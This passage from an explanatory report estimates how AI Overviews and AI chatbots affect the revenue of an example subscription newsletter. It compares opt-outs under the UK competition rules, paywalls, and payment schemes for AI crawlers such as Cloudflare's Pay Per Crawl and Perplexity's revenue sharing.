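If Overviews have already reduced the newsletter's search visits by 16%, 16,800 a month remain. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of clicks. At that rate, the newsletter would lose about 1,340 visits a month by opting out, and eventually $2,700 a year. One site estimated a 21% share for all of Google's AI features, which would raise the loss to about $7,100 a year. Both estimates may be too high, because some of those readers would click the newsletter's ordinary link instead.

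If opting out removed the Overview from every search that now shows one, the newsletter would return to 20,000 visits. If it removed none, the newsletter would get about 15,460. To match the 16,800 visits it had before opting out, the Overview would have to disappear from roughly three in ten of those searches. That is conceivable for a newsletter with its own data, but very unlikely for one that explains tax rules.

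The switch is more useful for paid text, because publishers that show Googlebot their locked posts can now keep that text out of Overviews without losing their search ranking. But it also removes their free posts from the AI features, at least until Google lets publishers choose for each page.

### The British rules

Google introduced the switch under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA's final decision of 3 June, orders Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI training and from the answers its AI features generate. Google may not rank or display publishers worse in ordinary search for doing so. The rule covers anyone who publishes on the web, so it protects one-person newsletters as well as newspapers.

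Many publishers wanted finer controls. Some asked for separate choices about AI Overviews and AI Mode, since a site that feels it has to appear in Overviews might otherwise have to accept AI Mode too. The CMA decided it had not yet seen a convincing case for this.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), and has three more months to add control over individual pages. It must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features. Google began reporting those clicks on 1 December. It is too early to judge the rest because the deadline has only just passed. The CMA will rely on compliance reports that Google must file, and can demand evidence if it has doubts.

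The rules don't require Google to pay. In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it planned to monitor the effect of its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers' content. The CMA's June decision allows it to act sooner if necessary.

The CMA expects that the right to refuse will strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. That is probably true of a large publisher with exclusive reporting, particularly once it can withhold single pages. A small newsletter has little leverage if Google can write the same answer without it. PPC Land adds that the default favours Google, because owners must notice and understand the switch before they can use it, and small publishers are the least likely to have someone watching for such changes.

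### The European case and the American lawsuits

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission has since sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), covers the same questions.

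AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026, later than in many other countries. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups had sent the Commission evidence from the launch by the end of October. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, but the investigation was still open. A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). That request goes further than an opt-out, because publishers could be paid while still appearing in Overviews.

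American publishers have had less success. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and the education company Chegg sued Google in 2025. They argued that Google uses its power in search to force publishers to supply text for AI, and that Overviews cost them subscription and advertising revenue. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026.

The publishers' theory depended on a bargain in which they supply content and Google sends visitors. Judge Mehta found that they had only an expectation of visitors, and wrote, "But an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Matthew Prince's old bargain may fairly describe how publishers behaved for 20 years, but the court found no agreement it could enforce.

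The other claims failed on different grounds. The companies hadn't shown that search and the AI features were separate products that Google had tied together, according to a Japanese account of the ruling, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). Their claim that Google was trying to monopolise a market failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. The case ended without a ruling on their state-law claims.

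Mehta expressed some sympathy for publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying, but thought that antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation. The judge had rejected similar claims from another publisher in March (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The companies can appeal, and the ruling doesn't decide whether Google broke copyright law. For now, some American publishers have the opt-out switch because Google chose to offer it, and Google could presumably take it away.

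### Registration walls and paywalls

Publishers can lock posts without Google's cooperation, but some readers leave when they reach a locked post. Research from before AI answers gives a rough idea of how many.

In 2010 the newspaper company Gannett put paywalls on the websites of three local American papers. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in a 2013 study that visits fell by 51%, and by more among younger readers. A less drastic change worked much better at the New York Times, which altered how many articles, and from which sections, people could read free. Sinan Aral and Paramveer Dhillon found that reading fell by about 10%, but subscriptions rose by 31% over seven months and brought in more than the paper lost in advertising.

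The Times is again a weak guide to how a paywall would affect a newsletter that new readers find through search. Those readers also have an easier alternative than they did in 2010 or 2013, because they can now go back to the search results and read the AI Overview.

Companies that sell paywall software present registration walls as much safer. Piano, one of these vendors, found that registered users pay far more often than anonymous visitors, but its figure doesn't measure the effect of making everyone register. A wall would add people who only wanted to finish the article, and they might rarely pay.

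The more recent evidence on newsletters is also indirect. Beehiiv's 2026 report favours locking exclusive material, while the newsletter that Owens described gained by giving more away. Neither result comes from an experiment that randomly showed some visitors a locked post and others an open one.

The advantage of a wall over blocking crawlers is that the writer collects more email addresses from the people who still visit, even if the answer engine gets its facts elsewhere. The newsletter can then email those readers whole posts and leave only the openings on the web, where crawlers can read them.

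### Which choice suits the example newsletter

The table starts from the case where Overviews have taken 16% of the newsletter's search visits. Churn and price stay the same, and the revenue shown is the level at which the newsletter would eventually settle.

| Choice | Conditions | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave free posts open | No further change | $73,600 |
| Block training crawlers only | No visits lost | $73,600 |
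| Block all chatbot crawlers | Loses 100 chatbot visits a month that sign up at 9% | $72,900 |
| Opt out of Google's AI features | Overviews still appear, and their links had supplied 8% of search visits | $70,900 |
| Registration wall | Sign-up rate doubles to 5%, the extra sign-ups pay at a third of the usual rate, and visits hold steady | $98,100 |
| Registration wall | The same, but visits fall by a quarter | $73,600 |
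| Paywall on every post | Visits halve, and the remaining visitors pay at the old rate | $36,800 |

Under these conditions, the newsletter should leave its free posts open and stay in Google's AI features. If the writer objects to AI training, the newsletter can refuse it, but even that could lose some visits if Zhao and Berman's result applies to small sites. Exclusive material should go behind a server-side paywall.

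A full paywall makes sense only if it at least doubles the share of visitors who pay. That might happen at an investing newsletter whose readers can charge it to their employers. A newsletter that gets most of its readers from recommendations would also risk less with a full paywall, because those readers arrive with some idea of what they are buying.

The registration wall could bring the largest gain, but the result depends almost entirely on how visitors react to it. If the wall raised the sign-up rate only from 2.5% to 3%, and the extra sign-ups still became paying subscribers at a third of the usual rate, losing 6% of visits would cancel the benefit. Some people who would have signed up after reading a post will refuse to sign up before reading it.

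The writer could test the wall by showing it to a random half of visitors and counting how many in each half eventually pay. Counting only sign-ups would overstate the wall's benefit, since it forces people to sign up. If the sign-up rate doubled and visits held steady, a year's visitors would produce about 294 payers in the half with the wall and 221 in the other, a gap too large to put down to chance. At a 3% sign-up rate, the totals would be about 236 and 221, and the writer couldn't tell whether the wall had helped. She would also need to wait well beyond the year, because many readers take months to start paying.

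## Whether payments from AI companies can replace lost subscribers

Publishers who don't want to block crawlers or lock their posts could instead charge AI companies for using their writing. Supporters of this approach no longer expect the clicks to come back. They argue that companies that earn money by answering questions should pay the writers they rely on, even if nobody visits those writers' sites. Conroy, whose employer Cloudflare wants to process these payments, would base the price on the answer rather than on the crawl or the click. When Cloudflare tightened its rules on crawlers in July 2025, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said AI companies and publishers could work as partners once the companies could no longer take articles for free.

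For the example newsletter, the amount to replace is $6,400 a year, its eventual loss if AI Overviews take 16% of its search visits.

### Licences for large publishers

The biggest payments come from contracts between one AI company and one publisher. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide to AI payments from Prebid, an organisation that makes open-source advertising software. The guide cites a reported deal in which OpenAI pays News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, and no intermediary takes a cut.

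Even a large licensing deal can bring in little compared with subscriptions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its journalism in AI products. The Times now earns about $127 a year from each digital subscriber, so $25 million is about what 200,000 of them pay in a year. The Times added more than twice that many in the third quarter of 2026.

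Few publishers get such a contract. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023, while about 50,000 publishers earn money on Substack alone. Negotiating a deal takes lawyers and staff time on both sides, which could easily cost more than a small newsletter's licence is worth. Cloudflare sells tools to publishers who want these deals, yet Weiss and colleagues concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the revenue publishers have lost.

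### Charging for each crawl

In July 2025 Cloudflare tried to open this market to smaller sites. It began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains and introduced Pay Per Crawl. Pay Per Crawl lets site owners allow each crawler in for free, block it, or charge it a flat price per page (Cloudflare, *Introducing pay per crawl*, 2025).

When a crawler requests a page that has a price, Cloudflare replies with the price and code 402, the web status code for "payment required". The crawler can then repeat the request and agree to pay. It can also include a maximum price in its first request, and if the page's price is within that limit, it gets the page at once and pays only the page's price. Each request carries a cryptographic signature so that another program can't run up a bill in the crawler's name. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

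If a crawler's owner has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare, "charge" has the same effect as "block", because the crawler gets the 402 reply and no page.

The lowest price a publisher can set is $0.001 a page, according to Rijo, and Cloudflare takes an undisclosed share. In the earlier example, a chatbot company fetched 6,000 of the newsletter's pages in a month and sent it 12 readers. At the minimum price, the fetches would bring in $6 before Cloudflare's share. The 12 readers are worth about $2 at the usual sign-up rate, or about $7 at the 9% rate that Owens found for ChatGPT. The newsletter gets both the money and the readers if the company agrees to pay, but neither if it refuses. The writer could reduce the risk of losing readers by charging only training crawlers, which rarely send any.

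A publisher can ask for a higher price. To earn $6,400 from those 72,000 yearly fetches, the newsletter would have to charge about 9 cents a page. Cloudflare hasn't named the crawlers that pay through its system, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would accept that price.

### Charging for each use

Under Pay Per Crawl, an AI company can pay once for a page no matter how many answers use it. In July 2026, Cloudflare began to replace the scheme with Pay Per Use, working with the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic.ai sells search results to companies that run AI agents and pays publishers when their pages appear in those results. You.com lets an agent buy a particular piece of premium content when it needs it.

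Cloudflare's Pay Per Use scheme was in beta by the end of September. AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles billing and payments (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, describes payment only for the uses that buyers report. Publishers therefore have to trust the buyers' counts, whereas under Pay Per Crawl they can match each charge to a request in their own logs.

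Ceramic also tells publishers which searches led to their pages, which passage it showed and how high the page ranked. A writer could use those reports to learn what people want to know, which she used to learn partly from visits.

Neither Ceramic nor You.com disclosed what it would pay when Cloudflare announced the two arrangements, PPC Land noted. Ceramic's prices suggest that the amount is tiny. Ceramic.ai's *FAQs* say that rivals generally charge between $0.30 and more than $10 per 1,000 searches, while Ceramic's prices start at $0.05, or five thousandths of a cent per search. Ceramic has to cover its own costs from that before it pays the publishers whose pages appeared.

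You.com's approach fits paid writing better. If agents paid $1 per locked post, the example newsletter would need 6,400 sales a year. But someone whose agent can buy the one post she wants has less reason to subscribe, and replacing each lost $80 subscription would take 80 sales.

Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) invites sellers based in the United States to charge agents for each request. Its first users include Ceramic and the investing site Stocktwits, which sell access to software and data. A newsletter with a database might suit the service better than one that publishes essays.

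Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to Matthew Prince, OpenAI has started paying for hints to its crawler about when pages have changed. These hints could reduce income from Pay Per Crawl because the crawler would fetch unchanged pages less often.

### The September deadline

AI companies have little reason to pay for text they can take for free, so Cloudflare combined its payment plans with stricter blocking. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced new defaults that would take effect on 15 September. On any page that displays ads, new domains would block training crawlers and agents that fetch pages for a person. Search crawlers could still read everything. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the defaults would also apply to existing customers'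 new sites and to free customers who had never changed their settings.

Cloudflare intended to block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers on any site whose owner had refused to allow AI training, because each company uses one crawler for both search and training. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) called the plan the most aggressive attempt so far to make AI companies pay for what they read, but doubted that a single company could succeed.

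Cloudflare softened the plan before the deadline. In August, it let combined crawlers keep their access if their operators met four conditions on disclosing how they use pages (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). The final version, released on 15 September, has a new setting called "Disallow AI Training" that blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Google, Apple and Microsoft can still crawl for search, but Cloudflare updates the site's robots.txt file to ask that its pages not be used for training. Microsoft plans to start honouring that request in early 2027.

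Site owners can still choose "Block", but that now shuts out all three companies and also loses the site any visits from their search services. About 17% of sites on Cloudflare refuse to let their content be used for training, but fewer than 1% refuse to let it be used for search.

The deadline therefore put little pressure on Google to pay, because refusing training doesn't keep a site's pages out of AI Overviews.

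Cloudflare's new default blocking also doesn't cover newsletter pages without ads. Lee and Becker treat an ad as a sign that the owner wants people to visit the page. A sign-up form on a free preview also shows that, but the default covers only pages with ads, so a newsletter funded by subscriptions rather than ads has to turn on the blocking itself. An ad-free site that joined Cloudflare in late 2025 may have started with more protection than one that joins now, because the earlier default blocked training crawlers on every page of a new domain.

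### Sharing subscription revenue

Perplexity has offered publishers a share of what its own subscribers pay. Digiday reports that the company pools this revenue, including income from a $5 tier called Comet Plus, and gives 80% of it to publishers in its programme, keeping the rest. A publisher earns a share when people visit its site using Perplexity's Comet browser, when answers to searches in Comet cite it, or when Comet's AI assistant uses its content to complete a task. Few of these schemes pay for visits as well as answers.

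Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Perplexity had set aside an initial $42.5 million for publishers. If Perplexity paid that out in a year and every use counted equally, the example newsletter would have to account for about one in every 6,600 uses to earn $6,400. It would compete for that money with publishers including Fortune, Time and the newspaper company Gannett.

Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo has joined the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. A collective could suit small publishers because one negotiation covers many of them. But Yahoo is only one buyer, and a newsletter's income would depend on how often Yahoo's AI search used its posts.

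| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers a payment | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | OpenAI, Amazon and others | A negotiated contract | More than $250 million over five years for News Corp |
| Pay Per Crawl | AI companies that agree to pay | Each page fetched | At least $0.001 |
| Pay Per Use | Ceramic.ai | An appearance in search results | Publisher's rate not disclosed |
| Pay Per Use | You.com | An agent's purchase of one piece of content | Not disclosed |
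| Shared revenue | Perplexity | Visits, citations and completed tasks | A share of 80% of the pool |

### What small publishers receive

Figures on payments to small publishers are scarce. xpay's *Best content monetization platforms 2026* cites Digiday for the claim that only about 20% of publishers on another network, apparently TollBit, earn any revenue. xpay competes with that network, so it has a reason to repeat an unflattering number. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much those publishers earn.

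Doubts about payments to small sites predate Cloudflare's schemes. When Perplexity launched a programme to share advertising revenue in 2024, the marketer Ryan Jones predicted that AI companies would never pay anyone outside the top few thousand websites, according to Search Engine Journal. The programme included Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com. Automattic's founder, Matt Mullenweg, promised to pass payments on to sites whose content qualified, but didn't yet have details of how that would work.

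Writers on newsletter platforms may have to rely on the platform to charge AI crawlers for them. Cloudflare's controls apply to a whole domain, so whoever manages the domain decides whether to charge. A writer who runs the open-source newsletter software Ghost on her own domain could put the site behind Cloudflare and apply to join its program for charging crawlers. A writer with an address on substack.com or beehiiv.com can't set a price on her own. She would need the platform to join and pass on her share.

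Patreon shows how a platform can act for everyone who uses it. Lagonsin quotes Drew Rowny, its senior vice president of product, saying that the company blocks known training crawlers across the site but allows those that help people find creators through search. Blocking doesn't pay the creators, but a platform could use its control over crawlers to bargain for them. An offer covering thousands of newsletters might interest an AI company that wouldn't negotiate with a single newsletter.

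### Copyright and the price of permission

Publishers can ask AI companies for more money if using the publishers' work without permission would be illegal. The best-known American case so far gives newsletter writers only limited help. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books.

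Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 a book before legal fees, which is what 18 of the example newsletter's subscribers pay over the life of their subscriptions. The ruling left Anthropic free to train on books it had acquired lawfully. Crawling a free post doesn't involve a pirated copy, so the settlement is a poor guide to what the post is worth.

The law is unsettled, and news publishers are suing OpenAI over training. Agarwal and Sen point out that it has long mattered in copyright law whether a new use replaces the original and harms its market. Their experiment might help a publisher argue that AI answers do this, but they don't claim it settles whether a particular use is legal. A ruling that AI companies need permission to use an article to answer questions would probably raise the prices publishers can charge them much more than a ruling that covered only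 training.

### The break-even price

In the experiment, an Overview at the top of the page reduced clicks on the first ordinary result by about 0.11 per search. A search visit is worth 17 cents to the example newsletter, so an answer that replaces its top-ranked link costs it about 1.8 cents. At that rate, about 350,000 answers a year would account for its $6,400 loss.

The table compares that break-even price with prices from the schemes. It includes an assumed payment of half a cent because no publisher's real rate is public.

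| Payment per answer | Where the price comes from | Income from 350,000 answers | Answers needed to earn $6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 cents | All of Ceramic's lowest fee for a search | $17.50 | 128 million |
| 0.1 cents | Lowest Pay Per Crawl price, with a new fetch for every answer | $350 | 6.4 million |
| 0.5 cents | Assumed rate | $1,750 | 1.28 million |
| 1 cent | All of a $10 fee for 1,000 searches | $3,500 | 640,000 |
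| 1.8 cents | Break-even price | $6,400 | 350,000 |

If a search company that charges $10 per 1,000 searches gave the newsletter its entire fee, the payment would still cover only about half of the loss. If the missing readers were worth only 44% of an average search visitor, as Piano estimates, the break-even price falls to about 0.8 cents, and half a cent would cover about 60% of the loss. The break-even price is also lower for posts that rank further down the page, since they lose fewer clicks to each answer.

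These sums assume that the company whose answers replace visits also pays the publisher. Google isn't among the buyers in these schemes, and the British rules described earlier don't require it to pay. Payments from Ceramic or You.com would come from other companies' searches, which may not have replaced a visit to the newsletter. That income would be a small addition, whatever happens to Google traffic.

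A payment can also look better than it is at first, because subscription losses grow over time. Suppose Google paid half a cent for each of the 350,000 answers. The newsletter would receive $1,750 in the first year and lose only about $1,400 in subscriptions. In the second year the loss would reach about $3,400, almost twice the payment, and it would keep growing towards $6,400. A writer who signed a long contract after a good first year could lock in a price that was much too low.

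### Payment without a reader

Agarwal and Sen object that a payment may make up for some lost advertising revenue but doesn't give the publisher a relationship with a reader, which a visit can. Jaime Schultheis of the data company Bombora makes a similar point in The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026). Schultheis considers a licensing payment only half of a deal, with data on what people ask and read as the other half.

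The break-even price accounts for part of this objection because it includes the chance that a visitor subscribes and everything she would then pay. It leaves out the friends she might forward a post to, and the chance that she spends years on the free list before a new job gives her a reason to pay.

It also leaves out the risk of depending on one buyer. The example newsletter has 1,000 paying subscribers, and losing any one of them would reduce its income by at most $80 a year. An AI company that paid it $6,400 could cut its rate, or stop paying when its contract ended, and the newsletter would have fewer new readers to make up the loss. Agarwal and Sen worry that licensing could leave publishers highly dependent on Google. They also expect most of the money to go to large publishers, which have more bargaining power. They accept payment for each citation as a temporary remedy, but would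 also like search companies to make links to sources much more prominent, so that more people visit.

Supporters of payment can reply that if the visits are gone anyway, even $350 a year would cover some of the newsletter's costs. That is a good reason to join any scheme that leaves the free posts open to everyone else, but a weaker reason to join one that requires the writer to block every chatbot that doesn't pay. Under the assumptions used earlier, blocking all chatbot crawlers costs the newsletter about $700 a year in lost subscribers. Earning that back at the minimum Pay Per Crawl price would take 700,000 paid fetches a year.
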